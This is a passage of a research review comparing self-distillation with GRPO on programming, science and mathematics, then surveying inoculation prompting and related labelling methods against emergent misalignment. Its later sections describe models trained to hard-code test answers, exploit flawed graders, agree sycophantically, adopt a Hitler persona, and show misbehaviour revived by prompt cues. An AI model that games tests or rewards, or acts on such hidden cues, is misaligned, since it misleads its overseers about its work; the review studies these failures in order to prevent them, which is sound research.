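The strongest published evidence for SDPO came from programming, where Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems. In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, but reserved half of the problems for testing. They trained each model four times, with 200 updates per run. The table shows the change in percentage points.

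| Model | GRPO: new problems | SDPO: new problems | SDPO: training problems, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO's large gains extended to unseen tests for the training problems, but not to other problems. A program that passes half of a problem's tests is usually correct and passes the rest. Holding back tests, as the original study did, is therefore a weak check of generalisation. SDPO also reduced the number of structurally different programs that Qwen3-14B wrote for each training problem, which suggests that the model had settled on particular solutions.

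The retest also reproduced the original result. After 80 updates, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems for all three models. By 200 updates, GRPO had overtaken it on both Qwen models, though not on Olmo.

GRPO was less successful than the comparison suggests. It gained about 20 points on the training problems with each Qwen model, but less than 5 of those points carried over to new problems. Half of the 131 problems is about 65, so a change of 2.5 points amounts to fewer than two problems. The evidence that SDPO does harm on new programs is strong only for Olmo. For the Qwen models, it is safer to conclude that SDPO's gains disappeared. The training set was also very small, and SDPO generalised worst from small sets in the mathematics experiments.

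### Science questions and tool use

Hübotter and colleagues had already used separate questions to test science and tool use. Adhinarta and colleagues added a test of each model on the subjects it had not trained on. The table gives accuracy (%) for Qwen3-8B and the average change, in points, on the other four tasks.

| Training task | Before | After GRPO | After SDPO | Other tasks: GRPO | Other tasks: SDPO |
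|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 | +1.2 | −12.8 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 68.9 | 77.7 | +1.6 | −16.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 76.2 | 73.5 | +1.2 | −7.1 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 72.4 | 73.1 | +0.9 | −12.5 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 66.3 | 53.5 | −2.1 | +0.9 |

SDPO's gains hold on new questions in the same science subject and are about as large as GRPO's. This supports the proponents, because a developer may need a model for only one kind of task. In tool use, the model trained with SDPO ended less accurate than the original model, at 53.5% after 200 updates. The 68.5% that Hübotter and colleagues report was the best accuracy reached during training.

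Training with SDPO on any science subject made the model much worse at the other tasks. Training on biology, for instance, lowered its accuracy on materials science questions from 59.0% to 32.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

A difference in learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may explain part of this. SDPO's rate was ten times GRPO's. The researchers had found GRPO unstable at the higher rate, but they don't report results for SDPO at the lower one. Larger updates can make a model forget more, whatever the training objective. When Kim and colleagues lowered SDPO's rate tenfold in mathematics, the decline was slower but ended at the same level. This makes the learning rate a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out for science.

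### A solution to the wrong problem

On-Policy Self-Distillation, which puts a reference solution in the self-teacher's input, has reported gains in mathematics. In its original form, the student answers directly, while the self-teacher uses Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Either the reference solution or the thinking mode could therefore produce the gain.

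Adhinarta and colleagues separated them by switching the self-teacher's thinking mode on or off and giving it the right solution, no solution or the solution to a different problem. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy (%) on three sets of competition problems. Before training, the model scored 19.3 when answering directly and 63.1 in thinking mode.

| Self-teacher's thinking mode | Solution in its input | Student answers directly | Student in thinking mode |
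|---|---|---|---|
| On | Right one | 33.1 | 65.0 |
| On | None | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| On | For a different problem | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| Off | Right one | 19.5 | 64.6 |
| Off | None | 20.4 | 64.5 |
| Off | For a different problem | 19.1 | 64.9 |

The correct solution helped no more than a solution to a different problem. Almost all of the improvement in direct answers came from using a self-teacher in thinking mode. The students learned to reason at length even with thinking mode switched off, and they often wrote the marker that closes a block of reasoning without having opened one. This is useful if a developer wants longer answers, but the students could already reason that way in thinking mode.

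Across all the Qwen3 sizes and Olmo, the right solution gave the best average in only 3 of 18 comparisons, each time by less than a point. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, went from 37.0 to 41.2 with the right solution and to 40.2 with a wrong one. The solution's content may therefore contribute a little for Olmo, but most of the gain came from something else, possibly the self-teacher's instructions, which in every version were to explore different approaches and backtrack if necessary.

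These students gained slightly in thinking mode, while those trained by Kaur and colleagues got worse. The two results are consistent, because the students that improved wrote their training responses with thinking mode off. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way, its accuracy in thinking mode barely changed, from 59.1% to 59.0%. When they trained it with thinking mode on, its accuracy fell to 53.2%.

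### Whether the updates point towards higher reward

Some proponents justify self-distillation by arguing that its updates approximate those of reinforcement learning. This would be true of an ideal teacher that made every correct response more likely by the same factor:

$$\pi^*(o \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, e^{R(x,o)/\beta}$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $\beta$ sets the size of the factor, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Adhinarta and colleagues show that the gradient of the reverse KL divergence from the student to this teacher is

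$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(\log Z - R(x,o)/\beta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,o)]$$

The $\log Z$ term disappears because a constant weight on a model's own samples has no average effect. Lowering the divergence is then the same as raising the expected reward, and the forward divergence gives the same direction.

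A real self-teacher may be far from this ideal. The researchers measured how far by comparing each method's first updates with the direction that would raise reward on new problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The last column repeats SDPO's change in accuracy on new programming problems.

| Model | GRPO's similarity | SDPO's similarity | SDPO's later change in accuracy |
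|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.121 | −0.167 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.070 | 0.013 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.422 | 0.062 | −9.9 |

SDPO's update direction was worse than GRPO's on all three models. In mathematics, all 24 versions of On-Policy Self-Distillation on Qwen3 models had negative similarity, between −0.205 and −0.067. GRPO's updates varied a great deal from run to run. The self-distillation updates were nearly identical, which is the steady signal that proponents promise, but they were in the wrong direction.

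However, this measurement predicts the final result poorly. Under SDPO, Olmo had the highest similarity but also the largest loss. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, the version with a thinking self-teacher and no solution had a similarity of −0.157, yet it more than doubled direct-answer accuracy on the problems used to define the good direction. The similarity describes a tiny first step, and training takes many larger ones. The similarity is good evidence that the self-teacher isn't the ideal teacher in the formula, but the accuracy tests are better evidence about whether self-distillation works.

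Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, compared directions at individual tokens. They sampled many continuations from each of a response's branching points to estimate $s_k$, the student's chance of success after choosing token $k$. The best local change to that token's score before it becomes a probability is proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(k)\,(s_k - \bar{s})$$

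where $\bar{s}$ is the student's average chance of success at that point. In the invented example, this raises "wait" and lowers "so", whereas the self-teacher does the reverse, giving a similarity of −1.

The researchers tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on short reading and knowledge questions. On average, the teachers' guidance pointed slightly in the right direction, and more so when the student's response was wrong. For Qwen3-1.7B on the reading questions, the guidance's similarity to the right direction was 0.058 on wrong responses and 0.001 on correct ones. The other three settings showed the same pattern, though in one the difference could easily be due to chance. When a student is already heading toward a correct answer, the teacher's disagreements are often about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4".

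The positive averages don't contradict the negative ones in the October study, because guidance can help with the problem at hand, which Armandpour and colleagues measured, without helping with other problems, which Adhinarta and colleagues measured. The token-level method could also settle whether words like "wait" raise a student's chance of success at the points where a self-teacher discourages them. Neither count of those words establishes this.

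### Changes that limit the damage

According to Kaur and colleagues, recent versions of On-Policy Self-Distillation leave tokens that express deliberation out of the loss because training was otherwise unstable. This protects the words that critics worry about, but not ordinary words or calculation steps where the reasoning could go in different directions.

Giving the self-teacher less information also helps. When Kaur and colleagues replaced the full solution with only the final answer, the models stayed closer to their original accuracy on long responses but gained less on short ones. The researchers suggest that brief hints, like those Cursor used for Composer 2.5, may be safer than complete solutions for the same reason. Armandpour and colleagues found no context that was best in every case. Compared with a full solution, a summarised one nearly doubled the similarity for Qwen3-1.7B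 but slightly reduced it for Qwen3-0.6B.

Kim and colleagues tried to make the self-teacher sound less certain by telling it to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. Words of doubt rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, still far below the unaided model's 182.5, and most of the loss in accuracy remained. Keeping the self-teacher fixed worked better than updating it with the student. An updated self-teacher picks up the student's growing confidence and then increases it further.

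Another approach keeps the reward in the training signal. Pan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues train with GRPO and use the self-teacher only to adjust how much credit each token receives. Adhinarta and colleagues left these methods out because they wanted to test self-distillation alone, so their negative results don't apply to these combined methods. The token-level results also suggest using the self-teacher only on failed responses, but this remains a hypothesis because Armandpour and colleagues measured directions without training a model.

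Most of the tested remedies prevent a loss without improving performance. For example, training with thinking mode off left Qwen3-4B's performance almost unchanged.

### The comparison that would decide

The disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest, because the studies differ in several ways at once. Overlap between training and test problems explains most of the conflicting results in programming. In science, where there was no overlap, models trained with SDPO did well on the kind of question they had trained on and badly on other kinds. In mathematics, the clearest losses came when the student model reasoned at length during training and its self-teacher had a full solution. The same method was roughly harmless when the student answered directly.

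These experiments provide less evidence about written feedback, the original reason for SDPO. The self-teacher received error messages only on programming tasks, often alongside a successful response. Adhinarta and colleagues replaced the correct solution with an irrelevant one only for On-Policy Self-Distillation, so their results don't show whether SDPO's student learned anything from the error messages.

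The deciding experiment would make that substitution for feedback. The self-teacher would read error messages from the student's own program in one version, messages from a program for a different problem in another, and the same instructions with no messages in a third. It would never see a solution, and it would use the same thinking mode as the student. Researchers would train on several thousand varied programming problems and test on whole types of problem left out of training. They would give GRPO the same number of sampled responses and choose each method's learning rate on a third set of problems. Training responses would have to be as long as those in the test, and the researchers would report accuracy at several length limits.

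If the right messages helped more than irrelevant ones on new types of problem, that would show the student had learned from the content of the feedback. If the right messages helped only on the training problems, the critics' objection would apply to feedback as well as to solutions. If all three versions improved equally, the improvement would be due to the instructions. To support the proponents' larger claim, the version with the right messages would also have to beat GRPO on the new types, including when the models could write at full length.

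## What labelling bad behaviour does to a model's behaviour elsewhere

Developers label bad responses so that a model can learn from them without adopting the behaviour. They train a feedback-conditional policy (FCP) on labelled wrong answers, and Korbak and colleagues kept toxic text in the pretraining data but marked it as bad with a token. Critics reply that the model still learns the behaviour and can show it when the label is missing or when a prompt happens to resemble the label.

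Training a model on one bad behaviour may also cause others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Much of the evidence about labels comes from attempts to prevent it with inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave that instruction out at deployment.

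### Changing the prompt and keeping the response

Inoculation prompting changes only the condition. If $s$ is the added instruction, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,o) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, s)\big]$$

and the deployed model answers from $x$ alone.

Suppose the first token of an unwanted habit has a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.90 with it (the figures are invented). The gradient on the token's score, which the model converts into a probability, is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is about ten times larger without the instruction (0.98 against 0.10). Training changes weights that the model also uses for every other prompt, so a large update is likely to spread the habit. With the instruction, the model already shows the habit, so training changes little.

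The formula is the FCP's with $s$ in place of $c$. An FCP needs comments that vary with the response, but an inoculation instruction is usually the same for every example, so it gives no information about which response will follow. If the explanation above is right, the instruction works only through what it meant to the model before training.

### Learning one trait out of two

Two teams published the technique in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) started with a harmless case, rewriting answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained models on these answers with an instruction to speak Spanish or to use capitals, then tested them on other questions without that instruction. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct displayed only one of the two traits, with a standard system prompt and with one that also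 asked for brevity.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals: standard prompt | English in capitals: brief | Spanish without capitals: standard prompt | Spanish without capitals: brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 35% | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96% |

The model learned to produce English and ordinary lower case separately, though no training example was in either. The result for Spanish was less reliable, because a small change of prompt moved the rate from 35% to 75%. The instruction to speak Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals, the trait the researchers wanted to keep.

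In another test, they labelled only the unwanted half of the data, which is closer to how an FCP or Korbak and colleagues' tokens work. Half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Trained without instructions, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples had an instruction, it reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues then tried three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that exploit a flawed grading rule, and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. A single instruction that described the assistant as malicious removed nearly all of the misaligned answers to eight standard questions. But the models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without the instruction. They suggest this is because the instruction described malice in general and not the coding fault. A developer who wants to remove that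 fault would have to name it in the instruction.

### Four flawed datasets

In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still learn a useful skill from data with a known flaw. They repeated most experiments at least five times.

| Model and training data | Unwanted behaviour | Added instruction | Result without the instruction |
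|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B; Python solutions that hard-code the answer to a visible test | Passing the visible test and failing two hidden ones | Write code that works only for the visible test | Less cheating and more correct solutions than after ordinary SFT |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct; restaurant reviews that score high whenever they mention ambience | Scoring by ambience | Expect higher scores for those reviews | The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
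| Gemma 2B Instruct; mathematics in which the user is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Treat the user's answer as correct | Less agreement with most wordings, at a small cost in accuracy |
| Qwen2-7B; persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | Harassment | Write a mean reply | Less harassment with four of five wordings, and slightly more persuasive replies |

Every training solution in the coding experiment cheated, but with two of the four instructions, the trained model solved more problems than it had before training. This was presumably because the solutions still taught it Python syntax and how to follow a request. RFT would have had no examples to train on, because its filter would have removed them all.

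Instructions unrelated to the flaw, such as a request to avoid another programming language, worked much less well, so a difference between training and test prompts can't explain the results by itself.

### Predicting which instructions will work

Wichers and colleagues also turned the explanation into a formula. Let $T^*$ be the strength of a trait in the training data, and $T_s$ its strength in the untrained model when the prompt contains the instruction. The change in the trait under an ordinary prompt is then

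$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change under the instruction that carries over to the ordinary prompt. The formula assumes that training continues until the model matches the data.

Suppose the training data scores 90 out of 100 on a trait, the untrained model scores 10, and $k$ is 1. If an instruction raises the untrained model's score to 30, training adds 60 points, and the final score is 10 + 60 = 70. If the instruction raises it to 85, training adds only 5 points, and the final score is 10 + 5 = 15.

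A developer can measure $T_s$ before training, so the formula can help them choose an instruction without training a model on each candidate. In four experiments, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it protected the model was 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. These figures include neutral and unrelated instructions, so they partly reflect the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant text. Some results also conflict with the formula. Several instructions protected Qwen2-7B even though none had made it cheat on the coding tests before training. Wichers and colleagues attribute this exception to the base model's poor ability to follow instructions.

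Tan and colleagues tested this more directly by first teaching a model what an instruction meant. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak German when its prompt named it Alice and Spanish when its prompt named it Bob, then trained it further on German answers. When the prompt in this second stage was neutral, the model began to speak German as Bob too, but when the prompt named it Alice, it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. The name had no such effect on a model that had skipped the first stage. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker effect, so learned associations can inoculate a model, but not reliably.

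### Losing a wanted trait

The formula applies to wanted traits too. If an instruction also elicits a trait the developer wants to teach, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief. The model learned almost none of the brevity but nearly all of the playfulness. They then used responses that were empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful, and the model learned neither trait well. Playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction already accounted for much of the empathy.

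Small differences in wording can also matter. In the experiment on agreement with users, Wichers and colleagues changed only the word "behave" to "respond" in an instruction, and the instruction lost much of its effect. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about malice protected better than one that only used the word "evil".

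In another of their experiments, the word "owl" in an instruction seems to have mattered more than the attitude the instruction expressed. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 to love owls, then trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers that the copy wrote. The share of answers that named the owl as a favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Instructions about loving owls prevented this rise, and so did an instruction about hating them, but an instruction about loving birds did not.

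A developer may not find any instruction that elicits serious misbehaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to produce harmful advice or broad misalignment before training, possibly because the models refused. According to the formula, those instructions should offer little protection against the behaviours that developers most want to contain.

### Reinforcement learning and recontextualisation

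Both October papers used SFT on fixed responses. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, and broader misalignment followed. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a prompt that permitted such exploits, used both when the model produced its attempts and when it trained on them, reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% on tests without the prompt, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

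MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried an offline version, rewriting the prompts of finished attempts and running SFT on them. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this did not prevent misalignment, which was most evident in tests where the model acted as an agent. Changing a prompt after the model has responded may therefore protect less against misalignment than having the model respond to the changed prompt.

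In December 2025, Azarbal and colleagues described a variant called recontextualisation. The model writes its responses under a prompt $s^+$ that discourages misbehaviour, and then trains on them as if the prompt had been $s^-$, which permits it:

$$o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s^+), \qquad \text{then raise } \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, s^-)$$

For a coding task, the model might write a solution when prompted for general code, then be trained on that solution under a different prompt that allows it to special-case the tests. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this teaches a model to resist misbehaviour even when its instructions allow it. It should also keep some of the protection that inoculation gives, because any cheating left in the samples follows a prompt that accounts for it.

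Recontextualisation resembles distillation, since the model learns to behave under one prompt as it already behaves under a better one. The responses are generated with one input and used for training with another, as are the second attempts in Song and colleagues' method. Recontextualisation is also the reverse of truthful labelling, since an FCP would never be trained on an honest solution after a comment that describes cheating.

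### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues tested models with a wider range of prompts. They use the term conditional misalignment for misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues. Their paper is the main critical study of inoculation prompting, though one of its co-authors, Daniel Tan, was also first author of the paper that named the technique.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The model then gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of test responses. The training was repeated ten times with an inoculation, which was an instruction about playing unexpected characters. When tested without a system prompt, seven of these ten models gave his name as their own in no more than 1% of responses.

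When the researchers put the training instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. It also rose under some prompts that were similar only in form, including ones with the opposite meaning. One innocent prompt produced a rate of zero in some models and 90% in others, although the models differed only in the random choices made during training. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, as the persona then returned only under very similar prompts.

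Broad misalignment followed the same pattern but changed less. Without inoculation, 11% of answers were misaligned. With inoculation, 6% were misaligned under ordinary prompts and 13% when the prompt included the instruction.

They also retested the insecure-code dataset with an instruction describing the assistant as malicious. The trained models gave misaligned answers under several ordinary prompts, including some whose only instruction was to be honest. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so under the same prompts, so the prompts must have gained this effect during training.

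Such conditional behaviour can also develop without any label. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In the standard test, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the prompt was formatted like a coding task, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the training data, and 25.0% with 90%. The coding context had served as an accidental label. Any regular difference between the prompts for good and bad examples can do the same, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving labels out.

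### How the responses and their reasoning affect the cues

To find out why Anthropic's results were better, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to answer trivia questions wrongly under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When given that instruction with other questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on Qwen3-32B's responses, and 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own responses, prompts similar or opposite to the instruction had no effect. This fits the reduced-pressure explanation, because a model's own responses to an instruction are already likely before training. Training Qwen3-32B on its own responses did not help in the same way.

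Reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on another model's wrong answers and the reasoning that led to them, gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the training instruction. The rate was 6.3% after training on the same answers with the reasoning removed. The reasoning often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which gave a harmless reason for the behaviour, much as the instruction did. Training on a different set of model-written wrong answers, without reasoning, gave a rate of 18.4%, so most of the drop from 18.4% to 3.1% came from some other difference between the two sets of answers.

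These differences may explain part of the success in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and reasons before it answers, but they don't show that cues are harmless there. The 75 to 90% reduction comes from tests without the training prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### Similarity inside the model

A label can't fully separate two kinds of behaviour because the same weights produce both. As with critiques and answers, training on a response under one label therefore also changes the responses to other prompts. The effect should be largest when the network processes the two prompts similarly, even if they look different to a reader. This would explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can bring a behaviour back, since a sentence and its negation share most of their words and their subject.

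*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this account. The study measured how closely the model's internal state just before responding to various prompts matched its state under the training instruction. Prompts with a closer match brought back more of the unwanted behaviour, and similarity in internal state predicted this effect better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5.

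If users' prompts can too easily resemble a label made of ordinary words by accident, a developer could use a label that no user can write. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests this with a new token whose meaning the model learned in training. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, three prompts that resembled the training instructions but lacked the token all still raised misalignment. The same prompts had almost no effect before that fine-tuning.

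*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports more success with a trained label. In a test on Qwen, none of 1,040 typed prompts put the model in the same internal state as the label did. On a reward-hacking dataset, the unwanted behaviour leaked less than with other forms of inoculation, and no typed prompt restored much of it. The method did badly on the datasets of agreement with users and toxic Reddit replies. On a coding task, descriptions of the unwanted behaviour still brought it back in two of three models. A label whose effect is hard to reproduce with typed prompts therefore helps with some behaviours, but models can still produce unwanted behaviour without the label.

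### Good examples under other prompts

When every training example carries the same instruction, the dataset has no examples of how the model should behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, using datasets in which 95% of responses combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one. They used the instruction only with those mixed responses. They paired the clean 5% with various other prompts and repeated those clean responses until they made up a quarter of the training.

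The experiments with this method covered six combinations of model and traits, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The unwanted traits ranged from harmless, such as writing in capitals, to dangerous, such as giving bad medical advice. In all six, the models showed less of the unwanted trait under prompts that did not ask for it (leakage) than after ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped too, but less. Training on a full set of clean examples still gave the lowest average leakage, so a developer who has enough clean data should prefer it.

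The unwanted trait leaked much more when the researchers missorted mixed responses as clean, but leakage hardly changed when they put clean responses under the instruction. An overcautious reviewer is therefore safer than a lenient one. The extra clean responses also weakened the unwanted trait under the instruction, roughly in proportion to their share, as expected from cross-entropy training.

### Truthful labels and missing labels in the FCP

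This arrangement resembles an FCP, because the model trains on bad responses that follow one kind of text and good responses that follow another. An FCP should therefore have an advantage over ordinary inoculation, which gives the model no examples of good behaviour under a different prompt. The sorting results suggest that false praise for a bad response would harm an FCP more than false criticism of a good one.

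Truthful labels don't always reduce the pressure on a model to behave badly elsewhere, however. A comment that describes a bad response protects the model only if the comment already makes that response more likely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about equally accurate whether its prompt contained praise or condemnation, so at the start of training, condemnation would not have made wrong answers much more likely. Until such a model learned what the comments meant, training it on labelled mistakes would affect it in much the same way as training it on unlabelled ones.

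At deployment, inoculation prompting removes its instruction, whereas an FCP replaces one comment with another. Luo and colleagues' training objective always includes a comment in the input, so it doesn't determine how the FCP should respond when a user or program sends only the question.

In the toy case, averaging an ideal FCP's behaviour over the two comments reproduced the original probabilities, so a model without a comment might behave as it did before training. But it could also favour good or bad responses without increasing the training loss. In the NVIDIA study of labelled pretraining documents, the model performed about as well as an ordinary one when it had no label, which is consistent with the averaged behaviour. However, those documents were selected web text and code, not examples of deliberately bad behaviour.

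Conditioning on negative feedback might be useful to a user who wants harmful output. Luo and colleagues call it "rarely useful" in a footnote, but their model became far less accurate when they put a harshly critical comment in its prompt. For an inoculated model that misbehaves only after a secret password, Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest removing the password from incoming requests. A developer could likewise strip the special markers around an FCP's comments. However, the FCP receives the comment as text, so similar words elsewhere in a request might have some of the same effect.

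The FCP experiments also tested only mathematics and general reasoning. A model that learns to label wrong answers may not generalise in the same way as one that learns to label deception or dangerous advice, so the experiments can't show whether an FCP would avoid emergent misalignment.

### Testing with and without the label

An experiment on this question should test the trained model under four kinds of prompt. The table gives the results that would support each side, relative to a model trained only on the good responses.

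| Prompt at test | If the label contains the behaviour | If the label only hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Good label | As good as the comparison model | As good as the comparison model |
| Bad label | Bad behaviour is common | Bad behaviour is common |
| No label | As good as the comparison model | Somewhat worse |
| Near variants of the bad label | As good as the comparison model | Much worse, in ways that are hard to predict |

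Luo and colleagues tested the conditions in the first two rows, which can't distinguish between the views. The near variants should include prompts with similar wording, prompts with the opposite meaning and ordinary prompts that lead to a similar internal state. Researchers should choose some of these variants after training, so that the training data can't cover them.

Researchers would need one set of good and bad responses. They would train copies of a model on it with no labels, with truthful comments, with one inoculation instruction on every response, and with that instruction on the bad responses only. Another copy would get comments that don't match its responses, to check that the content of the labels matters. The researchers would test each copy for the wanted skill and the particular bad behaviour, and ask it unrelated questions that can reveal broader misalignment. They should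 give the untrained model the same prompts, because some of them may cause bad behaviour without any training. They should also repeat each run many times and report the worst results along with the average, since one prompt in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment had no effect on some models and a very large effect on others.
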